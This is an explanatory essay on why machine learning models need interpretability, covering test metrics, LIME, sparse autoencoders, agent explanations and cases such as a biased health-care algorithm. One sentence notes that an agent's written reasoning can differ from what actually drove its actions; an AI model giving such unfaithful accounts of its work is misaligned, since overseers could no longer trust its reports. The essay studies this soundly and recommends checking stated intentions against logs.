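# Why interpretability is needed in machine learning: test metrics, real-world goals and trust

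## How models are scored, and what it means to interpret one

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works or why it gave a particular output. A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data and only partly from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use models to estimate whether borrowers will repay, hospitals use them to read scans, and employers use them to sort job applications. Developers usually judge models by a score on test cases. Others, including some people affected by the results, also ask how the models produce their outputs.

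The current debate over that request goes back to a short workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word, and linked the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between test scores and what matters when a model is in use. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2018. A second founding text, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), offered a definition of interpretability and urged researchers to test it on people, for instance by showing someone an explanation and an input and asking them to predict the model's output.

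### A model that screens job applicants

Lipton's paper concerns supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer. For example, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied the records of a large American company that recruits analysts and data scientists. Its recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants after reading their résumés, yet only about one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers built a model to choose whom to interview.

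The model receives each applicant as a list of 106 numbers, called inputs or features. The inputs cover degrees, field of study, past employers, the type of job and whether an employee referred the applicant. A yes-or-no fact becomes a 1 or a 0. Each applicant also has a label, the answer that the model should learn to predict. Here the label is 1 if the company hired the person after an interview and 0 if it did not.

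Li and colleagues chose this label because they wanted to know whether a model could do better than recruiters. A common alternative is to predict the recruiter's decision to interview, which gives every applicant a label but trains the model to copy recruiters. Their choice left them with a much smaller set of examples, because nobody knows whether the company would have hired the people it never interviewed.

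The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training searches for weights that bring these probabilities close to the labels in the examples. Li and colleagues used a variant called the lasso, which penalises large weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Their training examples came from the applications of 2016 and 2017, which had led to 2,617 interviews.

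A model can do well on its training examples by learning coincidental patterns that will not recur. Researchers therefore hold some data back and score the model only on that. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025), a position paper on evaluation, treats this split between training and test data as the foundation of traditional benchmarking. The split is often random. Li and colleagues instead split by date, because in practice a company would train on past applicants and apply the model to future ones. They tested on applicants from 2018 and early 2019, 2,275 of whom had interviews.

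### What goes into a score

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test cases in which the prediction matches the label. It is a poor guide when one outcome is rare. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of a model that predicts for everyone that they will have no fatal traffic accident next year. Such a model is nearly always right but useless. The hiring data pose the same problem, since a model that rejected every interviewee would be right about nine times in ten. Li and colleagues avoided this by training and testing on balanced samples, in which the company had hired half the people. The model correctly classified 67 percent of the people who were not hired and 49 percent of those who were. The average is 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

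The main measure was AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case (here, someone the company hired) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. The hiring model reached 0.64, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

Scores of this kind need very little information. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of how researchers evaluate models, write the average error on a test set as

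R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, n is the number of test cases, xᵢ stands for the inputs of case i and yᵢ for its label. The symbol ℓ is a rule that assigns a cost to each pair of prediction and label. If the cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R̂(f) is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus that. The model appears in the formula only as f(xᵢ), its output. Its weights do not appear, and neither does anything about how it reached the output. AUC compares pairs of cases instead of averaging over single ones, but it too takes only outputs and labels.

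A model's test score matters mainly as an estimate of its average performance on an endless supply of similar cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out three conditions for reading the score this way, none of which requires anyone to understand the model. The test data must have played no part in building the model, the cases must be independent draws from one fixed population, and there must be enough of them.

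So researchers can score any supervised model, however complicated, without knowing what happens inside it. Li and colleagues also scored a second candidate, which combined the lasso with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are pooled. It scored 0.67, slightly better than the simpler model's 0.64. They kept the simpler model anyway, partly to match another model in the study and partly, they wrote, "for transparency".

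### Transparency

Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's broad definition, a system is interpretable if it can be explained or shown to people in terms they can follow. This covers both transparency and post-hoc explanation, which Lipton distinguished. Transparency means understanding how the model itself works. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output, produced afterward, that may or may not describe how the model works. Lipton did not consider the distinction absolute.

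Transparency comes in three levels. The most demanding, which Lipton calls *simulatability*, applies to the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. For the hiring model this means at most 106 multiplications, a long addition and one more formula, which would be tedious but feasible with a calculator. Decision trees are harder to classify because a tree may have thousands of branches, far too many to keep in mind, while any one applicant passes through only a handful of questions. Lipton concluded that the size of a model and the length of a single calculation may need separate treatment.

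A model has *decomposability* when a person can put into words what each input, weight and step of calculation means. In the hiring model, the weight on "referred by an employee" is the amount that a referral adds to or subtracts from an applicant's total before the model converts that total to a probability. A model whose inputs are anonymous codes is not decomposable, however simple its arithmetic.

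*Algorithmic transparency* is about the training procedure. For linear models, which use a weighted sum of the inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even with a dataset nobody has looked at. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, which pass the inputs through many successive layers of calculations. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, still sorts models by the three labels, but uses "algorithmic transparency" to refer to the path from input to output, not the training procedure.

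Lipton agreed with the common view that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not, but only on algorithmic transparency. On the other two levels, it depends on the models. No one could simulate a linear model with a very large number of inputs, and a compact neural network may be easier to work through. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) similarly argues that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users cannot be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight.

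Weights are also easy to misinterpret. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because people at high risk are more likely to get the vaccine. A milder version of this problem could arise with the hiring data, which record separately whether an applicant attended a top-25 American college and whether they attended a top-50 one. Every top-25 college is also in the top 50, so if both inputs have nonzero weights, the weight on "top 25" is only the difference between such a college and the rest of the top 50, not the full value of a top-25 degree.

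Neural networks can usually work on raw or lightly processed data, such as the pixels of an image or a series of medical readings, so at least their inputs are familiar. To perform as well, a linear model often needs inputs that experts have constructed by combining and transforming the raw data. Lipton had seen this in his earlier work on clinical records, where linear models came close to neural networks only with such inputs, which made them less decomposable.

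### Explaining an output after the fact

Post-hoc explanations can be sentences, pictures that highlight part of an image, or references to similar past cases. Lipton also counted people's explanations of their own decisions as post-hoc, because the process of explaining a decision may be separate from the process of making it.

A widely used method is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. It treats the model as a black box, meaning that it uses only inputs and outputs, and it explains one prediction at a time. Suppose the random-forest version of the hiring model gives an applicant a high score and the recruiter asks why. LIME first describes the applicant by a short list of features that a person can read, such as "has a referral" or "studied statistics". It then generates a large number of altered copies of the applicant with some of these features switched off, and runs each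 copy through the model to see what score comes back. Finally it fits a small linear model to the results by making the following sum as small as possible:

Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the real model's output for an altered copy z, and g(z′) is the small model's output for the same copy in its readable form. The factor πₓ(z) is larger for copies that more closely resemble the original applicant, so the small model's fit matters most for those copies. A cap on the number of features keeps the small model short. The recruiter sees a list of perhaps five features, each with a weight for or against.

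In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor never sees the model's internal workings. The list describes an approximation that behaves like the model for cases close to this patient's, and the features and weights could differ for another patient. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term local interpretability for knowing the reasons for a single prediction, and global interpretability for knowing the patterns a model follows in general. They expect global interpretability to matter more to someone looking for bias across all applicants than to one applicant who wants to know why they were rejected.

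### Language models and agents

This vocabulary developed around models that each make one kind of prediction. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and will then attempt almost any task a user can describe. They are scored on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. A model's MMLU score is the share it answers correctly, so like the hiring model's test accuracy, it is calculated only from outputs and correct answers.

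However, the conditions behind a test score are now harder to meet. Researchers used to train every model from scratch on the same training set. Moritz Hardt points out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that developers now train on huge collections of web pages, so an evaluator does not know what a model has already seen. One model may beat another because its training data happened to resemble the test. Benchmark designers also merge many tasks into a single ranking, and Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks of this type can change the order of the top models.

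*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two families of interpretability under different names: post-hoc analysis, which applies tools to a finished model, and intrinsic interpretability, which builds transparency into the design. It counts a method as intrinsic if the parts people can understand are used in the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A concept bottleneck model meets this test because it first predicts a set of human-named concepts and then bases its answer on those concepts alone. LIME does not, because changing its small linear model would leave the model it explains untouched.

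Some current research fits Lipton's scheme and this newer one differently. Sparse autoencoders break a language model's internal activity into many separate features, in the hope that a person can recognise what each one stands for. Gao and colleagues class them as post-hoc because they are applied after training and only approximate the activity they describe. But they are meant to help researchers find out how the model works, which was Lipton's question about transparency. Researchers usually call such work "mechanistic interpretability", another term without a settled meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of it, from a strict one that requires a claim about causes to a loose one that covers the entire field.

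The vocabulary has to be broadened further to cover agents. An agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a database. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a sequence of states, actions and observations. Success is a property of the whole run, so a benchmark can count successful runs without examining the steps within them. What needs explaining also changes, since a user may want to know why the agent chose one tool over another, or at which step it lost track of the task.

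Chaduvula and colleagues compared two ways of answering such questions on a pair of agent benchmarks. Methods in the style of LIME could show which general kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably locate what had gone wrong in a particular failure. In the second approach, a language model read the log of each run, without knowing the outcome, and marked which rules of good conduct the agent had broken. This identified specific faults. For instance, losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Many agents also write out their reasoning as they go. Chaduvula and colleagues treat this reasoning as the agent's own account of its actions, which can differ from what actually drove them, and recommend checking each stated intention against the log.

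## The argument from unmet goals to interpretability

Lipton explained the interest in interpretability by pointing to how little goes into a test score. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* makes the case in a few sentences and a diagram, which amount to this argument:

1. The usual metrics compute a score from a model's predictions and the correct labels, and from nothing else.
2. People who can get such a score for any supervised model still ask for interpretations.
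3. So these people probably have goals that the score does not capture.
4. Interpretations serve those goals.

People's requests for interpretability are indirect evidence that they have goals the test metrics don't capture. A buyer who knows a car's fuel economy and still asks to look under the hood presumably cares about something else too. Lipton expected such goals to be common, because much of what people want from a model is hard to write as a mathematical function. For example, a hiring model should balance productivity, ethics and legality. If a developer could write that balance as a function, they could include it in training and nobody would need to ask for more.

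This explains why people want interpretability but doesn't show that they need it. They need it only if interpretations help with the missing goals and nothing easier would work as well. Lipton offered little support for either condition. In the 2016 paper, Lipton wrote that interpretations serve hard-to-model goals "in all cases", but dropped that sentence from the corresponding passage of the 2018 version. The original paper also concludes that most interpretability techniques of the time did not fit the pressing problems. For example, few would help someone contest a decision.

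The need for interpretability is easiest to show when the goal is to inform someone. Lipton imagined a PhD student who asks her advisor where to submit a paper. If the advisor only names a conference, the student cannot combine the advice with what she already knows. She also wanted an explanation, and a record of how often the advisor picks the right conference would not measure whether she got one.

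*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that alignment, which is roughly whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend, "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. If that view of alignment is right, no number of correct outputs could establish that a model is aligned. But the paper also acknowledges that the powerful models behind many safety concerns are often proprietary, which makes them hard to analyse.

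Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They argue that interpretation could, if its methods were reliable, distinguish between two models that behave identically on a test, one through sound computation and the other through brittle shortcuts. In their example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor a man. The translation is valid, since Spanish requires a gender and the English sentence does not give one, so it would not lower a test score. Someone worried about bias would want to know whether the profession led the model to use the masculine form.

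Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that controls the choice. If all the doctors in the researcher's examples are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could be responding to doctors or to men. It is evidence of bias only if it responds to doctors, so the researcher needs examples that separate the two, such as women who are doctors or men who are not.

### Comfort and resistance to new methods

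People may ask for an interpretation only because they are uneasy. Lipton acknowledged that a person might feel more comfortable with a model they understand, even if the understanding has no practical use. Using transparent models to satisfy such requests might build doctors' trust in the short term but get in the way of better health care. Lipton warned against giving up predictive power as "a concession to institutional biases against new methods".

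Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, sets out when this cost arises. Let H be all the models a developer could choose from, and H_C the ones that count as interpretable. If L̂(h) is the average error of model h on the data, then

min L̂(h) over H_C ≥ min L̂(h) over H

The best interpretable model cannot outperform the best model overall. However, many different models often perform about equally well, and if one of them is interpretable, choosing it sacrifices almost no performance. In the hiring study, the simpler model's AUC was 0.03 lower. Fazelpour adds that a less accurate model does not always lead to worse decisions, because the outcome also depends on how people and organisations use it.

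Lipton suggested in 2016 that an explanation helps people contest a decision only if it makes claims that could turn out to be false, and if there is some way to change the decision when they do. An explanation designed to reassure people might make no such claims and offer no way to change the decision. Lipton compared this risk to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

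### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for interpretability arises when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, which is different from being uncertain. An estimate of a missile's location based on several sensors may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how far off it is likely to be.

The same is true of a test score. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen test cases right. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy on similar cases runs from roughly 88 to 92 percent. With 10,000 cases, the interval shrinks to between 89.4 and 90.6 percent. But the interval doesn't include error from leaving something out of the score, so if the score takes no account of discrimination, testing more cases will not show how much the model discriminates.

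Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which this happens. Scientists want knowledge, which nobody can define completely enough to optimise, so they ask for explanations they hope to learn from. Safety engineers cannot list every circumstance in which a complex system might fail. In ethics, an idea such as fair lending may be too abstract to encode, and a developer who encodes protections for particular groups may still miss a bias nobody considered. Sometimes an algorithm optimises a stand-in for the real goal, as when developers design a clinical system to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Finally, two goals, such as privacy and prediction quality, may compete, and people may have to balance them case by case.

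Competing goals fit the theory least well. Both goals may be exactly defined, but someone still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. An explanation can inform that decision but cannot settle it. Science is unusual for the opposite reason, since there an explanation is almost the goal itself. In general, Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible.

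### Adding the missing goal to the score

If the problem statement is incomplete, developers can try to complete it. Lipton agreed that richer loss functions and metrics would help with some problems, and gave cost-sensitive learning as an example. Suppose one cancer-screening model misses 10 tumours and raises 20 false alarms, while another misses 2 tumours and raises 50 false alarms. The first makes fewer errors, 30 compared with 52. But if a missed tumour counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the first model scores 10 × 10 + 20 = 120 and the second scores 2 × 10 + 50 = 70, where lower is better. This score reflects how serious each error is, which accuracy does not, and it still uses only predictions and labels.

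Researchers can also include more information in the score. Fazelpour notes that many formal definitions of fairness use people's membership in protected groups as well as predictions and labels. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that formal definitions like these led to much more research on fairness and privacy "without the need for interpretability".

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, can go further because the rewards can reflect how the system's actions affect the world. But someone still has to define the reward as a single number. Lipton doubted that this would solve problems such as fairness, where people struggle to define success precisely.

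Developers cannot add a goal to a score until someone has stated it, so interpretability can still help them discover what the score omits, such as a bias that no one suspected. Once they know about the bias, they can often write a test for it and may not need the interpretation again. Even the discovery does not always require looking inside a model. Lee and colleagues recount that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two, a shortcut that researchers found by experimenting with the inputs.

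### When nobody needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider an explanation unnecessary if mistakes have no significant consequences, or if researchers have studied the problem well enough, and validated the system in enough real use, that people trust the system despite its imperfections. Their examples of systems that don't need to be interpretable include postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, but they do not say which condition each meets.

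A machine that reads postal codes seems to meet both conditions. A misread code usually only delays a letter. The metric is also very close to the goal, since the right answer is the code the sender wrote, and many errors are discovered when letters arrive at the wrong place. Still, a late ballot or court notice can matter a great deal. If the machine has particular trouble with one style of handwriting, the same people's letters will repeatedly go to the wrong place, and the overall error rate will not show this. The postal service could detect the problem by breaking down errors by sender or region, without knowing how the machine works.

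Aircraft collision avoidance can qualify for the exemption only through validation, because a failure could kill hundreds of people. It is a good candidate, since the main goal is easy to state as distances and speeds, and engineers can simulate huge numbers of encounters. But near-collisions are rare, so much of the evidence has to come from simulations, which contain only the kinds of situation that engineers thought to include. A system could also lose its exemption without any change to its software if the evidence went out of date, for instance because large numbers of drones entered the same airspace.

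The aircraft example has another problem. If engineers wrote the system's rules by hand, they already understand how it works, so its safety record would be weak evidence about whether people should trust a model that no one understands.

### Whether people meet the same standard

People routinely accept decisions from other people whose minds they cannot inspect. Lipton remarked that humans have none of the forms of transparency on his list. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan developed this into an objection in 2019. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the objection in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that these systems should be more transparent is mistaken. The objection concludes that the concern is mistaken.

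The comparison has some force, because the reasons a judge gives for a sentence may omit influences the judge is unaware of. Zerilli and colleagues object to demands for a system's inner workings when a simpler account, such as a list of the factors that counted for and against someone, would match what a human official can offer. They do not oppose explanations in general.

One reply is that software is easier to inspect and redesign than a brain. In 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor led an automated system on the Boeing 737 Max to push the plane's nose down. The everyday explanation that the system "believed" the nose was too high would not help an engineer much, because the engineer needs to know that the design relied on a single sensor. When people can get this kind of knowledge with reasonable effort, the opacity of human brains is not a good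 reason to go without it.

Some models may also have no reasons in the everyday sense. An image classifier may depend on a combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. A simple list of factors would then be only an approximation, and it would be hard to check whether it reflected what the model had computed.

Even if humans and machines are equally opaque, the concern about machines may still be justified. People might reasonably conclude that they should ask more of judges and recruiters too. Zerilli and colleagues themselves want the standard of explanation to rise with the stakes, whether a human or a machine is deciding. The dispute is about how much explanation people can fairly demand, and its outcome does not affect Lipton's observation that test scores leave things out.

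### Other ways to reach the same goals

*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) most directly challenges the idea that people need interpretability. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a given technical property captures it. In many cases, people also want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, so treating its absence as the problem rules out other solutions too early.

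Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, a summary of the paper of the same title, illustrates one of the confusions, which is to treat an account of what caused a network's output as a justification for it. This would be like explaining why you gave an answer by listing which of your neurons had fired. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, similarly argue that understanding why a decision is correct does more for fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions than access to an algorithm's inner workings.

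In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) find the case for other solutions compelling, but do not think it makes defining interpretability pointless. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. On this view, a full account of a neural network's calculations is already an explanation, however long. Its complexity makes it harder to understand, and interpretation addresses that difficulty. The definition is clearer than most, although it leaves open how to tell what a particular person will find understandable.

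According to Pedeferri, Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability. But the point about means and ends weakens any general claim that interpretability is needed. Someone who insists that a model must be interpretable should be able to name the goal and explain why other methods, such as testing the model's behaviour, would not achieve it. This will be easiest when nobody can yet say what to test for. It may also be possible when it matters how the model reached its decision. For example, a lender could have a sound justification for refusing a loan even though the model had actually responded to the applicant's race.

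### Measures of interpretability are proxies too

Developers who want an interpretable model need a way to measure its interpretability, but their measures, like test scores, can fail to capture the goal. One common measure is sparsity, which for a linear model means having few nonzero weights. It is easy to compute and requires no human participants, but it does not measure whether a person can tell what the inputs mean. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask how anyone could use sparsity to compare a model that relies on a few features with one that relies on a few typical examples.

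Sparse autoencoders have this proxy built into their training. The autoencoder receives a list of numbers x describing the activity at one point in a language model. It converts them into a longer list of feature strengths h, and from these it produces a reconstruction x̂ of the original numbers. In a standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most of the strengths to zero. The formula doesn't measure whether a person can understand the features. Researchers hope that sparsity will make the features understandable, and then check the result with other proxy metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes six of these metrics in a benchmark called SAEBench. One tests whether a small number of features is enough to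 identify attributes of a text, such as its language.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined whether a high interpretability score means that an autoencoder is useful. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. To score usefulness, they amplified a feature, such as one for cake, while the model under study was writing. A language model then rated how well the text expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was.

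The two scores were only weakly related. Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree, was about 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, the scores put about 65 percent of pairs of autoencoders in the same order, compared with 50 percent for unrelated scores. When Wang and colleagues selected the features that were best at changing the model's writing, the relationship disappeared. The study shows that a high interpretability score on its own is weak evidence that an autoencoder will be good for a particular purpose. It does not show that the score is worthless, because a feature that is useless for steering a model might still help someone find a bias.

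*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the more basic problem that these metrics do not separate trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from ones with random weights. A network with random weights has not learned anything, so a metric that does not distinguish it from a trained model is a poor guide to whether researchers have found something the model learned.

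Claims about individual features can also go beyond the evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points to a gap between what a claim implies and what the method behind it can establish. For example, a researcher might notice that a feature is active whenever a model refuses a request and conclude that the feature causes refusals, but a correlation cannot show this. Findings may also fail to carry over to new data. Lee and colleagues cite a "refusal" feature that researchers identified from chat-format text but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

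Doshi-Velez and Kim propose checking the proxies against experiments with people doing real tasks. A hospital could measure whether doctors catch more of a model's errors when they see its explanations, and whether those explanations help as much as ones written by other doctors. Proxies are appealing largely because such experiments are slow and expensive.

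## How a good test score can miss the goal

A model can score well on a test and still fail the people who use it. The label may be only a proxy for the real goal, or the data may reflect people's past decisions. Training may produce any one of many models that score equally well but behave differently in use. A model can also change the thing it predicts, and people can learn to game it. An interpretation would reveal only some of these problems, and often a better test would work just as well.

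### When the label stands in for something else

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to pick out the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

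The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict their total medical costs for the next year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its program and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 and compared them with the patients' later costs and medical records. They wanted to know whether the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same average outcome for both groups. If R is the score, Y is the outcome, and B and W stand for Black and White patients, a calibrated score satisfies

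E[Y | R, B] = E[Y | R, W]

where E means the average. When Y was cost, this was roughly true. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. When Y was health, it was false. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

Both results can be true because the health care system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including discrimination by doctors, Black patients' lower trust in the health care system, and barriers to care that come with poverty. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how much care Black patients needed.

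The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the program from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Doctors corrected little of the bias when they decided whom to enroll. Enrolled patients were 19.2 percent Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

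Explanations of individual scores would probably not have revealed the problem. They would have listed earlier costs, diagnoses and medications, which are sensible reasons to expect high costs, and race would not have appeared. The researchers found the bias because they knew what the label was and had a second outcome to compare the scores with. Knowing the label is a form of transparency about training, but it does not require understanding the model's calculations.

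A better metric was enough in this case, but the industry was not using one. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three models of their own, identical except for the label. They tested them on a third of the data that they had held back, and looked at the patients with the top 3 percent of scores:

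| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted the outcome it was trained on best and the others reasonably well. A developer could have defended any of the three labels, but the share of Black patients in the group was nearly twice as high with one label as with another.

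The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, while keeping the rest of the training process the same, reduced this excess to 7,758, a drop of 84 percent. This fix may be harder elsewhere because it requires data about the real goal. Even in this case, there was no single correct measure of health.

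### When the data reflect past decisions

A label can also mislead when it measures exactly what people care about. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. As *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* recounts, the model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, but it arose because doctors treated asthma patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

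An example with invented numbers shows why a test would not catch this. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom have asthma. Its doctors sent every asthma patient to intensive care, and 5 percent of them died. On an ordinary ward, 20 percent of them would have died. The other 9,000 patients went to ordinary wards, and 10 percent died.

Developers train a model on a random half of these records and test it on the other half. The model learns to predict a 5 percent risk for patients with asthma and a 10 percent risk for everyone else. About 25 of the roughly 500 asthma patients in the test half died, so the predictions look right.

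Now compare this with a second model that gives asthma patients a 20 percent risk. That is the number the hospital needs when it decides who can safely go to an ordinary ward. One common score is the squared difference between the prediction and the label, where the label is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived. If a model predicts a risk of p for every asthma patient, its average error on those patients in the test data is about

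0.05 × (1 − p)² + 0.95 × p²

This comes to 0.0475 for the model that predicts 5 percent and 0.07 for the one that predicts 20 percent. Lower is better, so the dangerous model gets the better score. A larger test set would only make the developers more confident in the wrong choice.

If the hospital then moved asthma patients to ordinary wards, deaths per 1,000 of these patients would rise from 50 to 200. The mistake would show up in new records only after those 150 extra deaths.

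Of the problems in this section, this one makes the best case for interpretability. If the model is simple enough to read, a doctor can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk and recognise that something is wrong. No metric calculated from the same records can reveal the error, because every asthma patient in them received intensive care. Records from a hospital that sent some asthma patients to ordinary wards might help, but they would also mislead if doctors there had picked the mildest cases.

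Reading the model reveals the error only because the doctor already knows that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. The same error in the weight on an obscure blood test might look like a discovery. A doctor who suspects the asthma pattern can also check it without understanding the model, by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the results. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this type of test a contrastive evaluation. But someone has to think of testing asthma first, whereas a readable model shows its effect along with those of all the other inputs.

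D'Amour and colleagues mention a similar case in which a neural network diagnosed skin lesions partly from surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they already judged to be cancerous. The marks helped the network on test images, but they would be missing if the network were used before a doctor had examined the patient. Highlighting the parts of an image the network relied on could expose the problem quickly. Testing the network on images without ink could also expose it, once somebody had noticed the marks.

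### When equally good models behave differently

In the asthma and ink cases, the data favour the fault, so a developer who retrained the model would expect the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues studied a different problem, in which the data do not determine what the model will do. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data.

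A small invented example shows how this happens. A model judges whether fruit is ripe from its redness, x₁, and its softness, x₂, both measured from 0 to 1. Its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

All the fruit in the data belongs to one variety, in which redness and softness are always equal, so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives the same output for a given fruit. One model may use only redness (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0) and another only softness (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1), and they score the same on any test that uses only this variety. Suppose the grower then adds a variety that stays green when ripe. For a ripe fruit with a redness of 0.1 and a softness of 0.9, the first model outputs 0.1 and the second outputs 0.9.

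Nothing in the training data favours redness over softness, so which model the grower gets may depend on an arbitrary detail of training. One such detail is the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. Large neural networks have far more weights than the grower's model, and so far more ways to reach the same score.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the problem in systems as good as those companies deploy, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In each area, they trained a system repeatedly on the same data, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, and confirmed that the resulting models scored about the same on ordinary held-out data. Then they gave each model *stress tests*, which check for a particular behaviour that the ordinary score does not guarantee.

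Some stress tests measure performance separately for each group, such as each skin type. Others use data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs with added noise or images from a different instrument. The contrastive evaluations described earlier change one thing about an input to test whether the output changes when it should not.

In all the areas studied, models that performed almost identically on the ordinary test performed differently from each other on the stress tests. They differed in how well they coped with changed conditions and how fairly they treated different groups. A conflict between the training data and the real task could explain all the models getting worse by the same amount, but not these differences between them.

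The result undermines the common habit of treating two models with the same score as interchangeable. It also limits what an interpretation can establish, because an explanation of how one version of a model works may not apply to the next, even if the developer changed only the random seed.

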